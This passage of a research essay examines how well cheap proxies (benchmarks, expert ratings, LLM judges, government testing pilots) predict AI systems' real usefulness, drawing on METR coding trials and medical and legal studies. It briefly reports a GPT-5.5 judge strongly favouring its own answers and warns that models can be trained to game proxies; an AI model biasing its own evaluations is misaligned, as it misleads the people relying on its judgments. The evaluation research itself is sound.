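The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they can't see how long the other method would have taken.

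### Why AI slowed them down

The developers could ignore the AI whenever they liked, so it should not have slowed them down if they had known its effect. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors, since it would lead people to keep using a tool that slowed them down. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they had more experience with. The AI did worse because the projects were large and complex. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility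 with older versions.

Most of the explanations the researchers ruled out for the slowdown were possible flaws in the experiment. Developers rarely used AI when it was forbidden, doing so in 3 of the 54 recordings checked from those tasks. The times they reported were also reliable, since the slowdown on the same tasks was 24% based on their reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

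The effect of practice with the tool was harder to assess. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 50 hours, and including that person's tasks reduced the gain to roughly zero. The developers may also have accepted taking 19% longer in exchange for easier work. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but the trial measured only time.

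Most of these checks compare small subgroups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them. Even the main interval nearly reaches zero, and it widens under a method that also accounts for which developers happened to take part. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the large savings everyone predicted, but weaker evidence that the tools caused a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues say their result does not show that AI fails to help most developers, or that later models would fail to help the developers in the trial. Someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot even with the tools available at the time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 Google engineers finished an assigned task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The two trials are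 compatible, because an engineer given an assigned task has less private knowledge of the code than someone who has maintained it for five years.

### The follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). By then many programmers used agents, AI tools that edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes with little supervision.

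| | First trial | Follow-up, original developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows a time saving. The change since the first trial is better supported. If the two estimates for the original developers were independent, a gap as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But only ten of the 16 original developers returned, and they may have differed from the six who didn't.

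METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so for many of them the control condition would mean giving up their normal way of working. Of the developers who did join METR's study, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The pay cut probably made both problems worse.

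After the first trial, one participant had already said they would probably not join another, for the same reason.

### How refusal biases the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would cut six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four to 40 minutes each, reducing the total from 1,000 minutes to 730, a saving of 27%. The developer doesn't want to risk doing the last four by hand, so they submit only the first six. The study then finds a saving of 5%, even though the coin flip assigns those six fairly and the researchers make no mistakes.

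Suppose a second developer has ten similar tasks, would save 60% of the time on each by using AI, and so declines to take part. The two developers together would save about 43% of their time with AI, but the study still finds 5%. Recruiting more people doesn't help if the new recruits are also the ones who would lose the least time by working without AI.

A third problem is that, after the coin flip, some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take 60 minutes by hand and half take 180, and AI saves 20% on both. The averages are 120 minutes without AI and 96 with it. If developers abandon two in five of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 105 minutes, and the saving appears to be only 9%. Adjusting for the forecasts would correct much of this, but not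 if developers abandon the tasks that turn out harder than they expected.

All three effects make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, so METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound. This reasoning assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them, which is not obvious after the first trial. If their expectations were unrelated to how much AI actually helps, holding back the tasks that seemed most suited to AI would not bias the result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalyzes the follow-up's data. The results are some evidence that developers' expectations were informative, since AI saved 12% of the time on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

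Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer might start three agents on three tasks and finish them all an hour later. If each task would have taken an hour by hand and the developer records an hour for each, the data show no saving, although the developer did three hours' work in one. METR reports that developers had trouble recording their time for this reason.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

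A benchmark avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to work without AI. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch before it becomes part of the software.

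METR (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one had been good enough for the project at the time. METR treated this rate as the maximum and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. If the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of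 the plausible range, the gap would still be about 16 points.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to solve the problem. METR suggests that these flaws make the slowdown of early 2025 a little less surprising. Models at that time could pass the tests on 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems, but developers would often have had to repair the passing patches before using them.

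The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study is application-grounded in that maintainers accept or reject patches as part of their real work, although no project was going to use the code.

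Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution, so they may fail a patch that solves the problem another way. This seems to have been rare here. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing the benchmark because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training.

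### Anthropic's output in 2026

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing each line.

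These figures make it very hard to believe that AI still slows such engineers down. A company would be unlikely to give most of its programming to a tool whose code usually needed rewriting. But the figures do not mean that 45 times as much code is 45 times as much useful work, or that a 90% share makes engineers ten times as productive.

If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's week and AI reduces that part to nothing, the engineer can do the old week's work in 70% of the time. That is a productivity gain of only 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), even though AI writes all of the code. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names human code review as one bottleneck. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which examines an earlier claim by the company's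 chief executive, argues that a 90% share is less impressive than it sounds. It also argues that the share depends heavily on which code one counts, and the prospectus doesn't define a contribution.

A change in what was counted could also explain part of the growth. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put the increase at eight times for the second quarter of 2026 and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. That figure was for code that a typical engineer merged, while the later figure of 45 times is an average of code contributed. A few engineers who each run dozens of agents could raise the average enormously without changing the typical engineer's output. Faster work may also account for part of the jump from eight to 45 within one quarter.

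When AI makes code faster to write, people also take on different tasks. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that an Anthropic engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years on them, so Claude did not save it four years of work. METR (2026) makes the same distinction in a survey of technical workers by asking about the value of what they produce as well as their speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken days, but get much less than several days' worth of value from it.

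Estimates based on finished work can overstate how much AI speeds people up, even when they count hours instead of lines of code. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each day's work by 41 contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year before. METR (2026) used records of seven of its own staff working with Claude Code and estimated that AI-assisted tasks went between 1.5 and 13 times faster. Both organisations treat their results as upper bounds, because without AI people would have done less, or done something else.

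Measuring how much more engineers achieve because of AI requires a comparison with similar engineers who lack it. A company could randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, agree on goals beforehand, and count how many each team had met three months later without causing a serious fault. This would also separate AI's effect from that of other changes at Anthropic since 2024, including changes in its staff and the size of its systems. But METR found people unwilling to join this kind of trial.

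### Results that go out of date

Developers in METR's first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025. By the time the paper appeared in July, Anthropic had released its next generation of models. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots took longer to come out, appearing about 16 months after its last participant finished. Paradis and colleagues warned in 2024 that their estimate might not hold for other tools or later dates.

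Publication delays matter more when models improve quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of software tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a result takes a year to publish, the tools it describes can handle tasks only about an eighth as long as current tools can.

The 19% slowdown is specific to the AI tools of early 2025. But the developers didn't notice it because they never saw the same task done both with and without AI, and a better model doesn't change that. Becker and colleagues also mention that programmers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, so a trial in 2027 could find a large benefit partly because its control group had lost practice. That benefit would be real for an employer deciding whether to take the tool away, but it would exaggerate how much more programmers can do than they could in 2024.

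METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which researchers could repeat as new models appear. Developers may agree to work without AI for a week even if they would refuse to do so for several months. However, these experiments would probably give less precise results. With 47 new developers, the follow-up's margin of error was about 12 percentage points either way. A trial a quarter of that size would have a margin of about 24 points, so it would probably miss a 20% time saving, though it could detect a 50% one. Researchers could combine several rounds, but they would have to assume something about how the effect changes between rounds, which is what they are trying to find out.

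METR is also considering assigning tasks to developers, which would stop them from withholding their own. But the developers would then no longer be working on code they knew well, which was also the weakness of earlier laboratory studies.

A company could instead stagger access to a new tool, giving it to some teams at once and to others a month or two later, in random order, and using the waiting teams as the control group. Since everyone gets the tool soon, fewer people have a reason to refuse. But the comparison covers only the first weeks, when users are still learning, and teams that know the tool is coming may postpone the tasks it would help with most. There may also be too few teams for a precise answer, just as the Kenyan trial needed more patients because it randomised clinicians. METR notes a similar trade-off in assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or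 without AI. Developers can no longer pick tasks according to the coin flip, but those who depend on AI have even more reason not to take part.

The last option is to compare one model version with the next, so that nobody has to work without AI. Merali's experiment with translators shows that researchers can measure such differences between models. Anthropic runs a simpler test on each model it releases, giving it the same program to speed up. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. The test also has no human user, but a company could randomly assign programmers' ordinary tasks to the old or the new model and compare the times.

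If each new version cut the time by 20%, two updates would reduce it to 64% of the original (0.8 × 0.8). Errors also accumulate. Five comparisons that are each uncertain by 10% give a combined uncertainty of about 22%. The chain must also start with a comparison to work done without AI, and for experienced developers that comparison is METR's 2025 trial, with its interval from 2% to 39%. Once the old model is much worse than the new one, developers may refuse to go back to it as well.

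## Cheaper tests that stand in for trials with real users

Trials with real users are slow and expensive, and METR's follow-up suggests that they can also lose the participants whom AI helps most. Developers and buyers will therefore keep using proxies for most of their decisions. Some proxies resemble real use more closely than exam questions do. One is simulated users, which did much better in the Oxford trial than the people they stood in for. Others use real assignments, expert readers, or language models that grade other models' work.

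### Benchmarks built from professional work

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each one, and a language model checks the tested model's reply against that list. *GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, asks models for the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and slides that people in 44 occupations produce. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

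The best agent's score on the last of these rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The later figure is Anthropic's own result for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

These benchmarks use realistic assignments, and the last two also judge the output as a finished product, but none of them includes the person who would work with the system. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare a human working alone with an AI working alone, so they test whether the AI could replace the worker. Researchers would have to compare a human working alone with a human working with the AI to find out whether it helps the worker.

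A replacement score says something about help only if we add assumptions about the worker. Suppose a project takes a designer ten hours. She gives it to an agent first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole project herself if the result isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds with probability p, her expected time is:

Expected hours = 1 + (1 − p) × 10

At a success rate of 2.5%, she needs 10.75 hours and would be better off without the agent. At 41.3%, she needs about 6.9 hours and saves almost a third of her time. But if checking takes five hours instead of one, she needs 10.9 hours even with the better agent. The formula also assumes that she always recognises a bad result and gains nothing from a failed one. A half-usable draft would help her more than the score reflects, and a mistake she missed could lose her the client.

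HealthBench came closer to testing whether models help when it asked physicians to improve models' replies. The physicians improved the replies of models from September 2024, but not of models from April 2025. Improvement was still measured against the benchmark's criteria, and no patient read the revised replies.

No published study appears to have compared scores on any of these three benchmarks with the results of people working with the same models. For some purposes that doesn't matter much. For example, the Remote Labor Index measures nearly the right thing for a client who plans to give an agent a whole project rather than have it help a worker.

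### Experts rating answers to real questions

Another method uses real questions from professionals. Experts rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Two studies from June 2026 used this method on the same kinds of medical tool and reached opposite conclusions.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) took 100 clinical queries from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Twelve clinicians at one institution scored AI answers to them one at a time on a four-point scale. General-purpose models did better on several of the rated qualities than specialised clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, which answers physicians' questions from the medical literature.

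*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The main result is a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither.

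| Win difference on accuracy | OpenEvidence users' questions | HealthBench questions | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 | +14 | +36 | +17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | −9 | +7 | −21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | −3 | +6 | −26 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | −8 | +2 | −23 |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities, which were clinical utility, source quality, completeness and ease of checking.

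In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. This could well be part of the explanation, because people learn what a tool is good at and take those questions to it. OpenEvidence still led on the HealthBench questions, but by less, which fits that account. Feng and colleagues also point to other differences, including that the studies used different numbers of raters and that the earlier one didn't match raters to the topic. Nobody can tell which difference mattered most, and a hospital that had read only one of these papers would have been too confident about which tool to buy.

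The ratings are also somewhat unreliable. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead, since it won even with shorter answers, but it probably explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result, because GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. A physician with a patient waiting might prefer the shorter answer. Agreement between raters who judged the same pair was low, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities, similar to the panel that reviewed Penda's records, and only 0.09 on ease of checking. In the main analysis, physicians rated the quality of the sources without seeing any citations.

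OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters, although independent researchers planned and carried out the analysis. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the survey.

This method uses real questions and qualified readers but leaves out the patient, the follow-up questions and the decision. Neither study recorded what physicians did after reading an answer, so neither can show that the higher-rated tool leads to better care.

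In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians at an Israeli hospital to bring 50 treatment dilemmas from their practice and rate AI systems' answers. Even though the questions were their own, the physicians' satisfaction had almost no relation to the quality of the citations. About 65% of the sources cited by OpenAI's o1 did not exist, but the physicians were no less satisfied with it. They were also no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, which invented no sources. Five physicians is a very small sample, and an answer with a false citation can still give good advice. But invented sources are among the easiest faults to find, and the ratings did not reflect them.

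### Language models as judges

Expert time is the main cost of these studies, so developers often have a language model do the rating instead. They give the model a question and two answers, and it picks the better one, which it can do thousands of times overnight.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge against ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared two models' answers to 25 questions in its field, and GPT-4 did the same.

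| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The judge scored roughly halfway between the 50% expected from a coin toss and the 73% or so expected from another expert. Telling it to act as an expert raised its score by four percentage points, or one question in 25.

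In the written reasons, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed such dangers and tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts worried about overwhelming a client. The judge agreed more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. The judge might therefore be a fair guide to which answer the public will like, but in the meal experiment people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the version they liked better.

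GPT-4 is now an old model. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with three much stronger judges, which rated the same pairs of answers as the physicians had. They compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four systems make six pairs, and five qualities make 30 pairs in all. The published averages therefore convert into counts, provided that no systems tied:

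| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| The three judges combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. But even Gemini got no more pairs right than a judge would by always putting the best system first and ranking the other three at random, which gives 22 or 23 on average. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate. GPT-5.5's disagreement is more serious, because it strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on all five qualities. Combining the judges didn't cancel out this bias. The judges used minimal reasoning and a plain prompt, so a developer who tuned them might get better results.

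Szymanski and colleagues had proposed that judges eliminate the weakest models and experts examine the rest. The newer results count against this proposal because the judges were least reliable about the lower ranks. A developer who used GPT-5.5 for the first step could easily have kept the system that physicians liked least.

Both studies checked the judge against experts' ratings, and nobody had checked those ratings against results with users. A good match at each step doesn't guarantee a good match overall. If the judge's scores have a correlation a with the experts' ratings, and the ratings have a correlation b with users' results, the correlation between the judge's scores and users' results can lie anywhere in this range:

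ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, both respectable values, the range is −0.27 to 0.97, so the judge could be an excellent guide to users' results or a slightly misleading one.

### Who writes the criteria

A judge usually does better with specific criteria than with a general request to pick the better answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, lay people and five language models to write such criteria for nutrition and mathematics teaching. They all wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing a model's output.

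The experts wrote criteria about facts, misconceptions and long-term learning, often with these in mind before they saw any output. Lay people cared more about presentation and ease of use. The models wrote low-level checks of whether the output followed the prompt. After the outputs were shown, all three groups wrote criteria about features already present, but only the experts and lay people also responded to errors and gaps.

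The study therefore recommends involving each group at the stage where it adds most. Experts seem most valuable at the start, before an output has shaped their idea of a good answer. This approach captures some of what users and professionals care about at a fraction of the cost of a trial, but it doesn't show that answers meeting the criteria help anyone.

In practice, developers may end up leaving experts out. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* follows a university team for 12 weeks as it builds a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The team wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and instructors. It staged four conversations instead but found them too few and too messy. It then had 18 experts type replies to a simulated instructor, which produced over 130 dialogues. The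 team used a model to expand the set to 1,000 dialogues, then trained the chatbot on them without checking them directly because time was short.

Evaluation followed the same pattern. In three 90-minute workshops, six experts revised criteria that the developers had drafted. Some found it hard to remember whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. Rating whole conversations proved too tedious for the experts, so the developers and a language model did it instead. The developers adjusted the model's prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ones.

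Each of these decisions was reasonable for a small team in a hurry, but two of them weaken the evidence. The team used ratings to adjust the judge, so it would need fresh ratings to show that the judge is accurate. The developers also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most outputs got a perfect score on it. Dropping such a criterion makes sense when the aim is to tell two models apart. But a criterion that every output meets may be the most important one for deciding whether a chatbot is fit to use, and the team would want to know if a later version stopped meeting it.

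In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) worked with specialists building a digital textbook and designed 20 measures of problems such as bias or an unsuitable tone. The specialists agreed more often about which of two responses was better when they could see the scores on these measures. But people who see the same scores will tend to agree whether or not the scores are right, so agreement alone can't validate the measures.

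### Public testing programmes

Two governments have supported attempts to test whole applications instead of models alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot of a programme called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to it.

ARIA tests AI applications at three levels. In model testing, the application is sent a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for something they choose themselves, such as planning a meal that suits their diet. Annotators label the conversations, and the human testers fill in questionnaires. An index called CoRIx combines the labels and questionnaire answers in what *Branching Out* (2025) calls a measurement tree.

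NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk. It warns against comparing scores between applications, so the scores in the table are comparable only within each row.

| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testers' own ratings | Annotators' labels of field tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
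| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

Testing with fixed prompts found much less risk than the field test for the TV guide, but more than twice as much for the meal planner. The meal prompts were demanding, including requests for a guest with coeliac disease and for burgers "the more raw, the better", and ordinary users may rarely ask such things. Both results are valid, since the fixed prompts covered hard cases and the field test covered typical use. But nobody could have predicted the field results from the fixed prompts, or even known whether to adjust the fixed-prompt results up or down.

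The overall score in each example is the worst of the three level scores. This is cautious, but it means the meal planner's final score of 6.30 comes entirely from eight scripted prompts, not from the people who used the planner.

ARIA's field tests involve real people with their own purposes, which most proxies don't. They still fall short of application-grounded evaluation because NIST uses a questionnaire to ask people how likely they are to cook the recommended meal, but doesn't record whether they cooked it or whether it suited their diet. NIST also didn't compare them with people who planned a meal without the application.

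Singapore's pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists applications that include summarising medical reports, investigating money laundering and screening job applicants. The pilot's findings are more about testing than about the systems. No organisation had suitable test data ready, so people and models had to create it. Checking only the final output was sometimes not enough, and testers learned more from the intermediate steps. Human evaluation was too slow for everything, and language-model judges needed careful design and comparison with human ratings.

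In 12 of the 17 cases, a person was supposed to check or act on the system's output. The evaluators on the foundation's list, from human experts to fixed rules, all assess the output, but none measures whether the investigator or the recruiter then makes a better decision.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that such testers reach the system the way users do, with the same tools and filters, and compare invented test cases with logs of real use. This advice is sensible and fairly cheap to follow. It makes the inputs realistic but doesn't show what users do with the outputs.

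### How a proxy could earn its place

Doctors accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug will prevent strokes because large trials measured both. Researchers could justify relying on an AI proxy in the same way by calibrating it, which means running a few trials with real users, recording the proxy for the same systems and tasks, and working out how well it predicts the trial results.

A few trials provide very few data points for checking a proxy. Suppose researchers test five systems with users and find a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and users' results. The 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the proxy might still be useless. With 20 systems, the interval for the same correlation would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, but researchers are unlikely to run a trial with 20 AI medical assistants.

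Researchers can learn more from each trial by comparing tasks as well as systems. ChatBench compared 396 questions, and the Oxford trial compared 30 combinations of model and vignette. Such comparisons show whether a proxy predicts which tasks users will find hard, but not whether it predicts which system will help users more, which is what a buyer usually needs to know.

A useful calibration trial would therefore record, for every case, what the user asked, what the system answered, what the user decided and how it turned out. Experts and language-model judges could then rate the same answers, and researchers could compare several proxies using data from one trial. The systems should differ clearly in quality, because researchers can't tell whether a proxy separates good systems from bad ones if all of them are good. At least one group should work without AI, because researchers can't tell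 from a ranking of systems whether any of them is better than none.

Researchers would then test the proxy on the next system by publishing its prediction before the trial and checking whether the result fell within the stated margin. If the proxy's predictions were accurate in several such trials, a hospital could reasonably accept the proxy alone for a small update to the same assistant, used by the same kind of staff. The hospital would need a new trial if the proxy's score went well beyond the range of the earlier trials, or if people began using the system differently. Developers may also start training their models to do well on the proxy, which can raise the score without helping anyone, so occasional trials would be necessary even if nothing else seemed to change.

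Feng and colleagues have already published their 620 questions with the four systems' answers and the physicians' ratings. A trial could give physicians those answers while they work through matching cases, and record their decisions, to test whether the answers that experts prefer also help physicians decide better.

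## What the cases share and where they differ

Only one of the six cases, legal work, produced a clearly favourable result, and its users were students. The table gives the main comparison in each case. Its last column gives a measure that was easier to obtain, for the same system or similar ones.

| System | Users | Compared with | Outcome measure | Result | Cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
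| Explanations of a fraud score | 3 professional analysts | The score without explanations | Share of possible revenue lost | No significant difference; slower with two of the three methods | Analysts felt surer and better informed |
| Medical chatbots | 1,298 members of the public | Usual sources, mostly web search | Right service chosen; relevant condition named | Service: no significant difference. Condition: worse | Models alone named a relevant condition over 90% of the time |
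| AI Consult in Kenya | 103 clinical officers | Officers without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with it, 2.0% without; no significant difference | Physicians reading records found 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Second opinion in Nigeria | 21 health workers | The same workers' plans before the advice | Treatment errors, judged by a physician who saw the patient | Down 0.9 points, not significant | Academic physicians reading notes of 59 selected visits: down 15.8 points |
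| Legal assistants | 127 law students | Students doing the same task without AI | Professors' grades; time | Better on four of six tasks, faster on five | Similar tools, tested without users, hallucinated in 17–33% of answers |
| Coding tools of early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Their other tasks, done without AI | Time per task | 19% longer | Developers forecast 24% less time |

### Where the cheaper measure misled

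The easier measure was clearly too favourable to the chatbots and the coding tools. It was probably too favourable to the fraud explanations too, although a study of three analysts and a few hundred orders was too small to rule out a slight benefit. The retailer's first study was misleading in a different way, because its artificial mix of orders made the fraud score look harmful and the explanations look like a partial remedy.

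In Nigeria, the academic physicians may have been right about the value of treating high blood pressure, so their reviews may not have misled anyone. The Kenyan case is also unresolved, because the reviewers may have found a real improvement that the trial was too small to detect in patients.

Law is the only case in which the test without users gave a worse result than the study with users, whose finished work contained few hallucinations. The comparison is weak because the tools and questions differed, but a difference in this direction is plausible. A test without users will underestimate how well a system works in practice if people discard its mistakes, and overestimate it if they leave out facts or overlook good advice.

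These six cases can't show how often proxy measures mislead. A trial that confirms a benchmark attracts less attention, so surprising results are probably overrepresented among well-known trials. Proxy measures have also correctly predicted results in use. In Merali's study, translators worked faster and better with models trained with more computing power.

### What each system was compared with

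A result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. People using chatbots in the Oxford study chose the right service about twice as often as guessing would, about as often as people using their usual sources, and much less often than GPT-4o alone. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search the web needs the comparison with usual sources, while a developer who wants to know how much the chatbot's conversations could improve needs the comparison with the model alone.

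The Nigerian results could also support two different decisions. On-site physicians found treatment errors in more than six in ten plans even after the health workers had read the model's advice. That figure should matter to a ministry that could put a physician in the clinic, and Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a Nigerian public clinic improved patients' outcomes. A ministry with no physicians to send needs to know whether health workers do better with the advice than without it, and the study found little difference.

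It is also becoming harder to compare AI-assisted work with work done without AI. Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would use at home, and note that AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in 2024. Given the same instruction today, many people would see an AI-written answer at the top of their search results. A repeat of the trial would partly compare one AI system with another, so a finding of no difference would have a different meaning.

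METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot only compares two models, it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which METR chose.

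### How far the measure lies from the final good

The cases differ in how closely they measure the outcome people want. Treatment failure at Penda's clinics is a fairly direct measure of whether patients get well. Percent dollar regret is close to what the retailer wants, although it depends on estimates of what each mistake costs. The other three studies measure an earlier step. The Nigerian study evaluates a plan, the Oxford trial evaluates an answer about an invented patient, and the legal trial relies on a professor's grade. A legal client wants a contract that holds up in a dispute, but a dispute may not arise for years.

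An effect is usually easier to detect early in this chain. Korom and colleagues measured it at several points in Penda's first study:

| Who judged the visit | Result for clinicians with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| A language model, GPT-4.1, reading the record | 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Physicians reading the record | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Patients, by phone after eight days | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3%; not significant |

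The share of patients who still felt unwell fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of about 12%, which is very close to the physicians' estimate. But so few patients still felt unwell that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The calls are compatible with a benefit as large as the physicians found, and also with none, so they don't show that the benefit disappeared before it reached patients.

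In software, the gain itself does seem to shrink between coding and the company's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of work at 718 companies, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

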